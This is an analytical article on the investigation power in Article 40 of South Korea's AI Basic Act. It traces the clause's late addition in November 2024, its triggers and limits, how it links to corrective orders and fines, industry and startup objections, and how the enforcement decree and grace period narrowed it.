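# The science ministry's power to investigate companies under South Korea's AI Basic Act

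## The AI Basic Act and how the investigation clause was added

The AI Basic Act is South Korea's general law on artificial intelligence. The National Assembly, the country's parliament, passed it on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Much of the Act supports the AI industry, with help for research, training data, data centres and small firms. It also places duties on companies that make AI or build products with it. Article 40 lets the Minister of Science and ICT investigate suspected violations of some of those duties. Officials can demand materials from a company and enter its premises to examine records. The Ministry of Science and ICT ("the ministry") added this article late, on the day a parliamentary subcommittee approved the bill.

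The law is called both a "basic act" and a "framework act" in English. *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, follows Korean guidelines in using "framework act", though the translator notes that "basic act" is more literal. Article 1 sets out two aims: protecting people's rights, dignity and quality of life, and strengthening national competitiveness. The dispute over Article 40 is partly about which aim comes first.

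### Who has duties under the Act

The duties apply to "AI business operators". According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act*, these are companies, organisations, government agencies and individuals that either develop AI systems and provide them to others or use another company's AI to offer a product or service. A firm that trains a language model and sells access to it is an operator, and so is a lender that scores loan applicants with that model. The Act also covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea, and large foreign operators with no Korean office must appoint a representative in Korea. The Act does not cover AI used only for national defence or security.

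Article 31 requires operators to tell users in advance if a product runs on generative AI (AI that produces text, sound, images or video) or on high-impact AI. They must also label generative output. If people could mistake a synthetic voice, picture or video for a real one, the operator must clearly tell them that it was made with AI, with some leeway for artistic work.

Article 32 covers very large models. Their operators must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the ministry. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, puts the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOPs, the number of elementary calculations used to train a model. It also lists state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad effect on basic rights among the criteria.

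High-impact AI is AI that may seriously affect life, safety or basic rights and is used in one of the areas listed in Article 2. These include drinking water, nuclear facilities, medical devices, hiring, loan decisions, biometric analysis in criminal investigations and the assessment of schoolchildren. Under Article 33, an operator must check beforehand whether its system is high-impact, and it may ask the ministry to confirm. If it is, Article 34 requires a risk management plan, a plan for explaining the system's results as far as the technology allows, protection for users, human oversight, and documentation of these measures. Unlike the European Union's AI Act, the Act bans no use of AI outright, and much of the criticism from civic groups stems from this.

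Companies also have to read the enforcement decree, a presidential order that fills in details the Act leaves open. The government drafts and issues it without a National Assembly vote. For example, Article 32 of the Act refers to a threshold for large models to be set in the decree, and the figure of 10²⁶ came later. When the Act passed, the law firm Shin & Kim noted in *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024) that the decree would also define the scope of high-impact AI and the specific criteria for meeting the duties, with more to follow in notices and guidelines. The Ministry of Science and ICT opened its draft decree to public comment in November 2025, so lawmakers had approved the power to investigate violations about a year before the details of what would count as a violation were available.

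### From 19 bills to one text

The first AI bill reached the Assembly in July 2020, according to the Ministry of Science and ICT's press release on the Act's passage, *인공지능 시대의 새로운 서막* (2024). Early drafts strongly favoured promoting AI. In February 2023 a subcommittee approved a merged bill based on the principle of "permit first, regulate later", and that August the National Human Rights Commission recommended removing the principle. The Korean Progressive Network Jinbonet, a digital-rights group, recounts this in its report with APC (2025), an international network of such groups. It says the ministry dropped the principle but did not add the stronger duties on companies that civic groups wanted. The bill lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in May 2024.

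The next Assembly started again with new bills, and its Science, ICT, Broadcasting and Communications Committee (the science committee) merged 19 of them. Shin & Kim count five from the People Power Party, which then held the presidency, twelve from opposition lawmakers and two from both sides jointly. All the People Power Party's lawmakers signed their colleague Jung Jeom-sik's bill, which Jinbonet describes as in effect the government's own proposal. The Ministry of Government Legislation's lawmaking manual, *2026년도 법제업무편람* (2026), lists bills that a member introduces on the basis of a government draft among the ordinary kinds. Jinbonet also complained that Jung's bill had too few obligations for operators of high-risk AI and lacked penalty clauses.

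Enforcement did come up before November, at a public hearing the science committee held on 24 September 2024, when ten bills were pending. According to The Korea Times' *First public hearing on AI law held in National Assembly*, Yoo Seung-ik of People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy (PSPD), a civic watchdog group, said the law would need effective enforcement measures to succeed. Bae Kyung-hoon, then director of LG's AI research institute, preferred a minimal set of standards that lawmakers could refine over time. (Bae later became science minister, and the ministry drafted the enforcement decree under him.) On 31 October, PSPD, Jinbonet and two other groups issued a joint opinion, *인공지능 법안에 대한 시민사회 의견서* (2024), which took positions on the main issues and individual articles of the 11 bills then pending.

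On 13 November the policy chiefs of the ruling and opposition parties agreed on the Act, according to Asia Economy's *AI Basic Act and Mobile Phone Subsidy Law Abolition Bill*. The science committee's bill review subcommittee took it up on 21 November.

### The sitting of 21 November 2024

The business daily Asia Economy published the fullest account of that day, *'Investigation Authority to Minister of Science and ICT' Clause Processed*, four days later. The subcommittee met at 10 a.m. and adjourned after five hours. The ministry added Article 40 to the text that day, telling lawmakers it needed the power for cases such as deepfake crimes, and they reportedly passed the article without much discussion.

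In the same five hours, the subcommittee also approved the Digital Inclusion Act and the repeal of a 2014 law on mobile phone subsidies. Both sides supported the repeal, but People Power Party members opposed an accompanying amendment, and one of them complained that a promise to abolish regulation had produced stronger regulation. The lawmakers' staff were also tired, because the full committee had spent the previous three days on a confirmation hearing for the head of the public broadcaster KBS, and some offices reportedly prepared for the subcommittee overnight afterward. One aide told Asia Economy that fights over broadcasting regularly push policy work aside in this committee.

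Another anonymous aide criticized Article 40 itself: "The state has gained the authority to arbitrarily investigate companies whenever it wants." The aide called this very strong regulation, at odds with the Act's purpose of promoting the industry, and said that there had been no discussion of it. "Whenever it wants" is an overstatement, because Article 40 requires that the ministry has found or suspects a violation, or has received a report or complaint. Promotion is also only one of the two aims in Article 1. The complaint about the lack of discussion is stronger, because an aide to a member of the committee that wrote the law is fairly well placed to know whether the clause was debated.

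PSPD also criticised the subcommittee, in a press release on 22 November, but its complaint was about the bill as a whole. It doubted that "one or two non-transparent reviews" left room for sufficient discussion. Civic groups wanted a stricter law that named prohibited AI (systems that harm human dignity, peace and safety) and punished its use. The merged bill had no such provision because industry feared excessive regulation, Asia Economy reported. Jinbonet's president, Byoung-il Oh, writing for APC, objected that such a contentious law had gone through only two subcommittee meetings. But the group's longer report lists the ministry's new authority under Article 40 to investigate and issue corrective orders (orders to stop a violation or put it right) among the improvements on the government's original proposal.

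Lawmakers reportedly approved the clause in an afternoon with little scrutiny, but most of the Act's enforcement depends on it. This gives a group that wanted a stricter law a practical reason to welcome it. Under the Act as passed, the ministry can fine an operator directly for failing to give users advance notice or, if it is a foreign company, for failing to appoint a required representative. Violations of the labelling, large-model and high-impact duties lead to a fine only if the operator ignores a corrective order under Article 40. Jinbonet thinks this indirect route is far too weak, but without Article 40 or something like it, the ministry could not have fined operators for violating those duties.

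The exact timing of the same-day addition comes from Asia Economy, and the claim that there was little discussion rests partly on anonymous sources. But other evidence fits this account. Jinbonet lists the power as new compared with the government-backed bill, and a ruling-party lawmaker soon complained publicly about the same thing.

### Park Jun-tae's objection

The full science committee approved the merged bill unanimously on 26 November, as the law firm Yulchon notes in *The National Assembly Passed the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Choonsik Yoo, who covered the vote for the news service MLex, wrote in *South Korea's basic law on AI moves closer to final approval* (2024) that specific details had not yet come out.

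The bill then went to the Legislation and Judiciary Committee, which checks other committees' bills for legal consistency and wording before the whole Assembly votes. When it met on the morning of 17 December, Park Jun-tae of the People Power Party, whose government had added the investigation clause, objected that the merged text contained provisions on fact-finding investigations that were not in the original proposals. Asia Economy's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee* quotes Park as saying, "Including content not in the original text is not a desirable legislative direction."

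Committees often rewrite bills, so Park's complaint is not decisive as a point of procedure. The Ministry of Government Legislation tells officials in its manual that the Assembly amends most government bills or replaces them with a committee's alternative text. The AI Basic Act merged 19 bills, so it was bound to contain some new wording. But the timing gives Park's complaint some force. The September hearing and the civic groups' October opinion dealt with the bills as their sponsors had filed them. If Park was right that none of those bills contained the investigation power, companies and civic groups had no chance to comment on it in either place, and the subcommittee's sitting was the only occasion to examine it before the text was settled.

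Asia Economy reports no answer to Park, though science minister Yoo Sang-im was present and answered other critics. Kim Yong-min of the Democratic Party, the main opposition party, worried that the exemption for defence and security was too broad, and asked whether it might cover uses such as tracking lawmakers' locations. Yoo replied that the bill was a basic law and that separate legislation could deal with defence. A culture ministry official asked for a duty to disclose training data, for the sake of copyright holders, and Yoo said the government had settled the matter that morning. The committee approved the bill, including Article 40, at the same sitting.

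### Passage and entry into force

By then, President Yoon Suk Yeol had declared martial law on 3 December and withdrawn it, and the Assembly had impeached him on 14 December. The parties presented the AI bill as legislation for people's livelihoods, which they could still work on together. The Assembly passed it on 26 December by 260 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions, according to Bloomingbit's *'AI Basic Law' Passed by National Assembly*.

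In its press release that day, the Ministry of Science and ICT described the law as the product of more than four years of gathering opinions. That is fair for the AI bills in general, and it compares well with the European Union's AI Act, which took about three years from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to its final form in May 2024. Article 40, however, went from first appearance to final vote in five weeks.

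The government promulgated the Act on 21 January 2025 as Law No. 20676, giving companies a year to prepare and the ministry a year to write the enforcement decree. The Assembly amended the Act once before it took effect. The amendments of 31 December 2025 renamed and enlarged the national AI committee, defined "training data" and created a legal basis for AI research institutes, among other changes (DLA Piper, *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*). Fact-finding investigations remained in Article 40 of the amended text, which the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) publishes in English. Article 38, which has a similar name in some translations, covers statistical surveys. The Act and its decree came into force together on 22 January 2026.

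## What starts an investigation, what officials may do and what can follow

Article 40 has three paragraphs. The first covers demands for materials, investigations and what triggers them. The second covers visits to a company's premises, and the third covers corrective orders. Article 43 covers fines.

### Two ways to start

According to Shin & Kim, the ministry can investigate if it either finds or suspects a violation, or receives a report or a civil complaint (the ordinary kind people in Korea file with government offices). An official who came across unlabelled AI video could therefore open a case without hearing from anyone outside the ministry.

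Asia Economy's English-language article *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act* says the government "can only initiate an investigation upon receiving a report", which leaves out the first trigger. This may be a translation error, because the article gives the rule as a reason for the industry's concern, and companies would have little reason to object to a rule that prevented investigations until someone filed a report. If the original meant that a report alone is enough to start an investigation, the sentence would fit both the law and the concern.

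Under Article 40, the minister "may" investigate after a complaint but does not have to. Startups later criticised the complaint trigger as too loose, but this discretion also helps them because it lets the ministry hold back during the grace period. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* reports that the ministry will investigate only in exceptional cases during that period.

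### Which duties, and whose

The suspected violation must concern one of five provisions. Two of them are the labelling duties, Article 31(2) for generative output in general and Article 31(3) for realistic sound, pictures and video. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) attributes their overlap to a drafting error. Park, who teaches law at Seoul National University, advised the ministry in 2021 against copying the European Union's approach, so this is a critic's reading, but the overlap is plain from the text. The distinction would still matter to an investigator, because a cartoon from an image generator falls only under Article 31(2), while a convincing fake photograph falls under both and needs a label that users can clearly recognise.

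Two more provisions concern very large models. Article 32(1) covers managing their risks, and Article 32(2) covers sending the results to the ministry. Officials can tell that a company has not sent its results without visiting it.

The last provision, Article 34(1), lists the measures that operators must take for high-impact AI. An operator can also comply through equivalent measures that the enforcement decree recognises. The ministry publishes detailed measures in a notice, but Article 34(2), in Park's translation, only lets it "recommend" them to operators. On a plain reading, a company that departs from the notice has not necessarily broken Article 34(1), and an investigator would have to show that it fell short of the Act or the decree.

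Some duties are not on the list. The ministry cannot open an Article 40 investigation merely because a company skipped the advance check for high-impact AI under Article 33(1). But if the system turns out to be high-impact, a company that never checked has quite possibly neglected the Article 34 measures too, and the ministry can investigate that. Impact assessments under Article 35 are also not on the list. Operators need only "endeavor" to carry them out, so an investigator would have little to establish.

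Officials can use Article 40 only against an AI business operator, and the ministry reads that term narrowly. Park gives the example of hiring software that one firm develops, a second resells, and a third uses to choose among job applicants. Under the ministry's guidelines, the first two firms are operators, but the third is a "user", whom the operators must protect. Officials could therefore examine the developer's and the reseller's records, but not the hiring company's.

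The same limit weakens the ministry's original argument about deepfake crimes. A person who makes a deepfake with somebody else's app is not an operator, and Park notes that such users make most deepfakes. The ministry can investigate whether the app labels its pictures, but it cannot investigate a customer who crops the label off.

For most Korean startups, an investigation is likely to be about labels. In early 2026, according to Park, no Korean model reached the computing threshold for Article 32, and the ministry said few existing uses of AI counted as high-impact, apart from self-driving cars at Level 4 or above (which need no human ready to take over, at least under set conditions). But many small companies sell products that generate text or pictures.

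### Documents, visits and the rules for both

The ministry's milder option is to demand materials from a company, and the matter may end once the company sends them. If it does not, officials can go to the company's offices and examine its ledgers and documents, as Asia Economy reported when the clause first appeared. The Future of Privacy Forum says officials can examine business records, operational documents and "other critical materials", a description broad enough to cover most of what a software company writes down.

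Officials would ask for different evidence depending on the duty. In a labelling case, they might want samples of output and the settings that control the label. In a case about a very large model, they would focus on the operator's risk assessments and its system for catching safety incidents. High-impact AI involves the most paperwork because of the plans that Article 34(1) requires. The explanation plan, for instance, has to include an overview of the training data. Documentation is itself one of the required measures, so a company that did the work but kept no record of it could still be in breach.

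South Korea's Framework Act on Administrative Investigations sets general rules for how agencies carry out inquiries of this kind. Its safeguards include prior notice, as a rule, and limits on repeat visits. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that officials inspecting a company under Article 40 follow established protocols for administrative investigations. For a small company, notice is probably the more useful protection, since it gives staff time to find records and call a lawyer. The limit on repeat visits would matter most to a company whose competitor kept filing the same complaint.

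### If a company refuses

The Act sets no fine for refusing an investigation. Shin & Kim list three acts that can lead to a fine under Article 43: failing to give users advance notice, failing to appoint a required domestic representative, and failing to carry out an order under Article 40(3). Withholding documents and refusing officials entry are not on the list. Park's outline of the sanctions for breaking the Act's duties includes only orders and administrative fines.

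This gap matters more for some duties than for others. A company accused of leaving labels off its pictures gains little by refusing to cooperate, because officials can generate a few pictures in its app and could base an order on what they see. But most of the evidence about high-impact AI is inside the company. If a lender refused to hand over the risk management plan for a loan-scoring system it sells to other lenders, the ministry would struggle to tell whether the plan was inadequate or did not exist. The ministry might order the lender to produce a plan, and the lender would risk a fine if it ignored that order. But the Act would not penalize the earlier refusal, which would have given the lender more time.

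So the power to investigate is weakest where the ministry most needs documents. Companies still have practical reasons to cooperate, such as their reputation and their future dealings with a ministry that also provides support for AI, but these are not penalties.

### From violation to order to fine

If an investigation confirms a violation, the minister can order the company to stop it, correct it, or both. A company that runs an image generator, for example, might have to add labels, or hold back unlabelled pictures until the labels work. The ministry can fine the company only if it fails to carry out the order. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about 20,000 US dollars).

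Advance notice under Article 31(1) is not on the investigation list, but a breach can lead directly to a fine, without an order first. Shin & Kim draw the same contrast in a later guide to the Act and its decree, listing a corrective order for labelling violations and a fine for missing notices.

| Duty | Can the ministry investigate under Article 40? | What leads to a fine |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice to users, Article 31(1) | No | The violation itself |
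| Labelling output and deepfakes, Article 31(2) and (3) | Yes | Ignoring an order |
| Safety of very large models, Article 32(1) and (2) | Yes | Ignoring an order |
| Checking whether AI is high-impact, Article 33(1) | No | Nothing |
| Measures for high-impact AI, Article 34(1) | Yes | Ignoring an order |
| Impact assessment, Article 35(1) | No | Nothing |
| Domestic representative, Article 36(1) | No | The violation itself |

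This makes some practical sense. Anyone who opens an app can see whether it gives notice, and a foreign company either has appointed a representative or hasn't, so neither question requires a search through company records. Whether a risk management plan is good enough is a matter of judgement, so it seems fair to tell a company what is wrong before fining it.

But the Act can, oddly, treat the less harmful breach more harshly. Park points out that advance notice has little value where users already know that they are dealing with AI. Yet a chatbot company that forgets to tell such users can be fined at once, while a company whose app produces unlabelled fake news footage first gets a chance to correct the breach. Labelling needs little more judgement than notice does, so the difficulty of the question does not explain why the Act treats them differently.

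The maximum fine is the same for every operator. A company with 10 billion won in annual AI revenue would lose at most 0.3 per cent of it. For a very large company, the fine would be negligible and the order more serious, because it may require changes to a product that millions of people use.

### An added consequence for foreign companies

Foreign operators with no Korean office may also have to appoint a domestic representative. According to Park, the enforcement decree sets four thresholds for this duty, and meeting any one is enough. Three concern size: total revenue of at least 1 trillion won in the previous year, AI revenue of at least 10 billion won, or an average of at least a million Korean users in the last three months of that year. The fourth is a history of administrative fines under the Act.

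Park's description of that fourth threshold does not limit it to particular fines, so a fine for defying a corrective order appears to count. A foreign company too small to meet the other three could therefore have to appoint a representative in Korea because it ignored an order about labels. If it failed to do so, the ministry could fine it up to another 30 million won, this time without first issuing an order.

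The representative would have little to do for such a company, because none of the tasks that the Future of Privacy Forum lists concerns labels. Those tasks are submitting safety results for very large models, handling requests to confirm whether AI is high-impact, and supporting safety measures for high-impact AI. The ministry would gain a contact within the country, which is of some use when a company abroad has already ignored an order.

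### A worked example

Suppose a startup in Seoul with eight employees sells an app that turns written descriptions into portrait photographs, using a model licensed from a larger company. A rival notices that nothing marks the portraits as AI-generated and complains to the ministry.

The startup is an operator, because it uses another company's AI to offer a product. The portraits look real, so both labelling provisions apply. The complaint satisfies the second trigger, whatever the rival's motive. The ministry could also have had grounds to investigate without the complaint, if one of its own officials had tried the app.

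The ministry must decide whether to act. During the grace period, it would generally not investigate a case like this one, which involves no deaths or serious harm. This example therefore assumes that the complaint arrives after the grace period and that no exception in the decree applies.

The ministry asks for sample portraits and an explanation of how the app labels them. The app may add a label that customers cropped out of the copies the rival saw. If the materials confirm this, there is no violation and the case ends without an order. The startup still loses some working days, which matters for a company with eight employees.

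Suppose instead that the rival was right, and the startup had kept putting off its plan to add labels. Officials may visit to look at its records, but the portraits are proof enough. The minister orders the startup to label its output. The startup adds a visible mark to each portrait, shows the ministry that the mark works, and pays no fine, even though it sold unlabelled portraits for months.

Suppose the startup ignores the order because it thinks labels will drive customers away. The ministry can fine it up to 30 million won. The fine is for defying the order, so adding the labels a week later would not undo the offence, though it would remove the reason for any further order.

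Even if the startup cooperates, the ministry could fine it directly if the app also failed to tell users in advance that it runs on generative AI, whatever the startup did about the labels. The rival didn't complain about this, but an official who opens the app to check the portraits will also see that the notice is missing.

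## What industry and startups objected to, and the answers they got

Internet companies began objecting to Article 40 within a week of the Act's passage, and startups and foreign technology firms joined them in 2025. They mostly asked for limits on the power, such as a higher threshold or a court's permission, rather than its removal.

### A complaint as grounds for an investigation

The Korea Internet Corporations Association, which represents platforms such as Naver and Kakao, published a paper on the Act on 31 December 2024, five days after the vote. According to Asia Economy's *Concerns Over AI Basic Act's Ambiguous Regulations Hindering Industry Development*, the association argued that allowing an investigation on the basis of a simple complaint set far too low a threshold compared with other laws and gave the government excessive power.

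The comparison depends on which other laws the association had in mind, and Asia Economy's summary doesn't name them. Article 40 has the same triggers as Article 63 of the Personal Information Protection Act, which lets the privacy regulator demand materials if it finds or suspects a violation, or if it receives a report or a civil complaint. The privacy law is harsher in one respect, because it sets fines for companies that withhold materials.

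The Telecommunications Business Act supports the association's claim better. Article 51 of that law lets the communications regulator act on a report, but the regulator must judge that a company has committed a prohibited act before sending officials to confirm it. It must also normally give the company seven days' notice of its plan. Article 40 of the AI Basic Act is therefore looser than this law but about as loose as another well-known Korean law, so the association's claim was too sweeping.

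There is still a good case against the complaint trigger. If a complaint gives officials reason to suspect a violation, they can already investigate on suspicion. The trigger only matters when a complaint has not made them suspicious, and those are the complaints companies worry about most. The ministry would lose fairly little without it, since it is probably most useful for vague complaints that officials could settle by asking the company one question.

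The association also complained about risk assessment, certification and advance impact assessments. But operators need only try to obtain certification, and the ministry can't use Article 40 to investigate certification or impact assessments.

### False reports from rivals

The association's chairman, Park Seong-ho, raised the risk of abuse at the science committee's hearing on 25 February 2025. He wanted the Act's support for industry to start first and its regulatory duties to wait two or three years. He acknowledged that the ministry had promised to use its investigative power only within a minimum scope, and asked for care to avoid infringing operators' rights. Asia Economy's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time* adds that competitors could file false reports, but this is the reporter's explanation of the controversy, not a quotation from Park.

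Article 40 doesn't exclude complaints from competitors. This is partly reasonable, because a rival may know the product well and be right about it. An official can disprove a false claim about missing labels by opening the app, perhaps without contacting the company. A false claim that a medical AI firm has no risk management plan could do more damage, because the official has to ask the firm for documents. However, few companies have duties for high-impact AI so far.

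For an ordinary startup, an arguable complaint is probably a bigger risk than a false one. A competitor who reports a label for being too small isn't lying, and officials may need time to work out whether the label breaks the law. By September 2026, companies had sent 461 online enquiries to the ministry's support desk for the Act, and 212 of them (46 per cent) concerned the transparency duties in Article 31, according to *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026). Some of the 212 may have been about advance notice, which Article 40 doesn't cover, but 조 names labelling as one of the two main sources of confusion.

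### The cost of responding

In April 2025, the ministry met small companies and startups to discuss the draft enforcement decree. One startup representative said a malicious complaint would force a company to divert staff and time to the investigation. For a firm with no legal team, "this process alone could destroy a startup in an instant," the representative said, according to Asia Economy.

This was a prediction, made nine months before the Act took effect, when no company had been investigated under it. It looks exaggerated for a complaint about labels, since the company would have little to send. A startup selling high-impact AI would have to produce much more, and a hospital or an investor might delay a deal until the ministry had finished.

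The objection is stronger as an argument that the burden on small companies is disproportionate. Some of the work of responding is the same for companies of any size, and Article 40 makes no allowance for small ones. Article 17, by contrast, gives small firms priority for support. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy*, a report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, criticises that preference. Lawmakers could also have favoured small firms in Article 40, for example by giving them more time to respond.

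The ministry replied that the decree might allow exceptions to investigations. This did not satisfy participants at the meeting, because the draft had no criteria for exceptions, and one said officials could interpret the term arbitrarily. By October, science minister Bae Kyung-hoon was telling lawmakers that startups did feel significant pressure from the investigation power, according to Asia Economy.

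The startups also wanted to know who would be responsible for a missing label. One representative described a startup whose AI edits video for a film production company. Under the draft, the representative said, the startup might have to tell the production company about the AI, but the production company would not have to tell its audience. If the production company removed the startup's watermark, the startup would still be fully liable.

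The last claim is doubtful. The Act requires an operator to label the output it provides, so a startup that can show it did so has a good defence. But it might have to show this in an investigation prompted by an audience member's complaint, which would take up the staff time the startups were worried about. They proposed giving the labelling duty to the service provider closest to the end user.

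### What foreign companies asked for

The most detailed objections came from the Business Software Alliance (BSA), whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon Web Services. In a filing on 2 October 2025, it asked the ministry to investigate only on reasonable grounds that a violation had occurred, and never on a complaint alone. The draft decree let officials decline complaints made for an improper purpose, and BSA wanted criteria for judging that purpose and a way to appeal. It also wanted officials to get a court's permission, such as a warrant, before entering a company's premises.

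BSA warned that a simple complaint could expose data centres and research labs in Korea, and all the information in them, to investigation, and that this would discourage investment. This seems unlikely in labelling cases, because officials can check a label without entering a data centre. It is more realistic for very large models, because the evidence of how a company manages the models' risks is mostly internal.

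A warrant requirement would be a major change, since neither the privacy law nor the telecommunications law requires one for visits of this kind. It might not help companies much. The AI Basic Act sets no fine for turning officials away, so a company can currently refuse a visit with little legal consequence. Refusing officials who had a court's warrant would be harder.

BSA also objected to regular reporting on very large models. The draft guidelines told operators to send the ministry their safety results every year, and within a month of learning about a new risk. BSA wanted companies to keep these documents and submit them only if the ministry was investigating actual harm. This is hard to reconcile with its request for reasonable grounds, because without regular reports the ministry would have fewer ways to find such grounds. It would often learn about a badly managed risk only after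 someone had been hurt. Article 32(2) of the Act also requires operators to submit their results, so the decree could not drop the duty.

By December 2025 the government was planning a grace period for fines. BSA replied in its second filing, on 22 December, that this was not enough, because the ministry could still demand materials, inspect premises and issue corrective orders. BSA said these measures would still create work for companies, expose sensitive information and damage reputations. It asked the government to suspend the duties in Articles 31 to 36. BSA was right that a pause on fines alone would leave the investigation power intact. The grace period that the ministry adopted in January 2026 also covers most investigations, which answers much of this objection, but the duties still apply.

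ITIF warned that broad authority to demand data "risks overreach". It recommended that the decree limit requests to information strictly necessary to check compliance, such as risk management records. The decree should also exclude unrelated business data, ITIF said, and strongly protect companies' confidential information.

According to ITIF, Article 42 of the Act already penalizes anyone who leaks company secrets learned through work under the Act, with a maximum of three years' imprisonment or a 30 million won fine. If this includes the ministry's investigators, as ITIF's description implies, an official who leaks a trade secret would face a heavier penalty than a company that defies a corrective order. But this penalty would not stop officials from asking for too much information, which ITIF's proposed limit on requests would address more directly.

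In its filing on the draft decree, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a US trade group, asked the ministry to delay enforcement by at least six months and preferably a year. It also opposed a draft rule that would make companies publish the main parts of their risk management for high-impact AI. The rule exempted trade secrets, and CCIA wanted it to exempt personal data, sensitive operational information and security details as well. CCIA did not comment on Article 40, but it accepted that regulators could review risk management documents in confidence when checking compliance. Article 40 gives the ministry much the same role for high-impact AI, so not every foreign trade group saw inspecting records as the problem.

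### How the ministry defended the power

Asia Economy reported in November 2024 that the ministry had justified the clause to lawmakers by citing deepfake crimes. Lawmakers would have been familiar with these crimes from that summer's scandal over sexual deepfakes that Telegram users made of classmates, teachers and other women they knew.

The example fits Article 40 poorly. The ministry can check whether a tool labels its output, but it can't investigate the tool's users. A label does little for the victim of a sexual deepfake, because the picture is humiliating even if everyone knows it is fake. ITIF adds that people can easily remove labels, and argues for laws aimed at specific harms instead. Some of the worst tools may also come from anonymous developers abroad, whose offices Korean officials cannot visit.

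Part of the argument holds up. If a Korean company sold a face-swapping app that produced realistic video with no label, the ministry could use Article 40 to confirm this and order the company to add one. Labels could reduce harm from fraud or political fakes, which work only if people believe what they see. The police would have little reason to pursue a company just for leaving labels out, so the ministry would fill a gap in enforcement.

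But the concern about deepfakes only justifies investigating compliance with the labelling duties in Article 31. It doesn't explain why officials should examine the risk management plan for a loan-scoring system, or the safety results for a very large model. Those duties make up three of the five provisions that Article 40 covers. The ministry had a better argument, that most of the Act's enforcement depends on Article 40, but Asia Economy's account of the sitting mentions only deepfakes.

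The ministry's other defences were more general. In March 2025, a senior official said that the government had decided to pass the law first because AI was developing so quickly, and to supplement it later through amendments or decrees. Asia Economy's *Criticism of the "De Facto Regulation Law"* quotes the official and reports that 65 experts had begun studying amendments, including changes to investigations and sanctions. The official's answer is reasonable for a term like "high-impact AI", which a decree can make more precise. It works less well for Article 40, because the Act itself lets the ministry investigate on a complaint, and a decree can add exceptions to that rule but can't rewrite it.

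The promise of minimal use also offers companies less than it seems to, because Article 4 of the Framework Act on Administrative Investigations already requires agencies to keep an investigation to the minimum that its purpose requires. The promise would add something if the ministry meant that it would open few investigations, but a later minister could change that policy. Digital Today reported that when the AI Basic Act took effect, the ministry again spoke of "minimum necessary regulation", this time about companies' duties and sanctions as a whole. Civic groups thought the draft decree had already gone too far in that direction and called its regulation "virtually non-existent", according to Lee (2025) in the business daily Hankyung.

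Asia Economy's coverage names lawmakers who criticised the clause but none who defended it, though the committee's minutes may record defenders. Park Jun-tae of the People Power Party objected to the clause's late addition, and in October 2025 Hwang Jeong-a of the Democratic Party urged the government to relax it.

Lawmakers introduced nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026, but none of those described in 안 (2026), *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, would change Article 40. Two would change the labelling duties that the ministry can investigate. Kim Woo-young of the Democratic Party proposed exempting simple editing, such as colour correction, which BSA had also requested. Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party proposed that AI developers add machine-readable marks and that companies building services on their models add marks users can recognise.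 Ahn's bill would partly answer the startups' question about missing labels, because an investigator would know which company should have added which mark.

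## How the enforcement decree and the grace period narrowed the power

The ministry narrowed its investigative power under Article 40 without changing the Act. It drafted exceptions for the enforcement decree, and these would last until the government amended the decree. It also announced a grace period, promising to hold back most investigations for at least a year from 22 January 2026. Although the grace period is only a policy, it protects companies far better than the exceptions do while it lasts.

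### Exceptions in the decree

When the ministry promised exceptions in April 2025, it planned to finish the decree by the end of June, but it did not present a draft until September. According to Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*, the draft let the ministry skip an investigation if it already had sufficient data or evidence, or if it judged that someone had complained for personal gain or to obstruct officials' work.

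The exceptions became Article 31 of the version the ministry opened to public comment from 12 November to 22 December. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls them "grounds to refrain" from investigating and shortens the second to complaints made "for improper purposes".

Under both descriptions, the ministry may skip an investigation but doesn't have to. Article 40 already let it ignore a complaint, so the exceptions add less than startups had hoped for. A company could not force officials to drop a case on the grounds that a rival started it. But officials could cite the exceptions when turning down a weak complaint, and the company could cite them when asking not to be investigated.

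Startups also wanted to know who would judge a complainant's motives. The ministry answered that the standards would follow two general laws, one on administrative investigations and one on civil petitions. This seems to leave the decision with the officials handling the complaint. The petitions law does limit one kind of abuse, because it lets an agency close further copies of a complaint it has already answered twice.

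"Personal gain" is a troublesome test. A rival's complaint nearly always serves the rival's business, but a job applicant who complains about a hiring tool also has something to gain. If officials read the phrase broadly, they could dismiss complaints from people the Act is supposed to protect. Motive is also weak evidence of whether a complaint is true. The ministry can still investigate on suspicion when a rival sends convincing proof, so the exception is most useful against malicious complaints that lack evidence.

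The exception for sufficient evidence would mainly save work by sparing a company from producing documents that officials don't need. It wouldn't excuse the violation. It also raises a legal question, because Article 40(3) provides for corrective orders after an investigation has found a violation. A company might argue that the ministry can't issue an order without first investigating. Officials could probably answer that checking the evidence was itself an investigation.

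On 24 December, two days after the comment period closed, the ministry named five issues that had drawn many comments. They included the definition of an AI business, transparency, safety and the procedure for confirming high-impact AI, according to MLex's *South Korea says AI Act enforcement decree to be finalized soon* (2025). The final decree is Presidential Decree No. 36053, which the president signed on 21 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Republic of Korea* (2026).

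The articles on companies' duties each moved up one number between the draft and the final decree, so the exceptions would now be in Article 32 if the ministry kept them in place. Neither Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) nor the International Trade Administration's guide to the final rules describes the exceptions. The drafts are therefore better evidence of what the ministry intended, but they don't establish the wording now in force.

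The final decree softened a related rule for foreign companies. Under the November draft, a foreign operator could have to appoint a domestic representative if the ministry requested data from it after an incident. The final version replaces that criterion with one based on past fines, so a foreign company can now answer a request for documents without taking on that duty.

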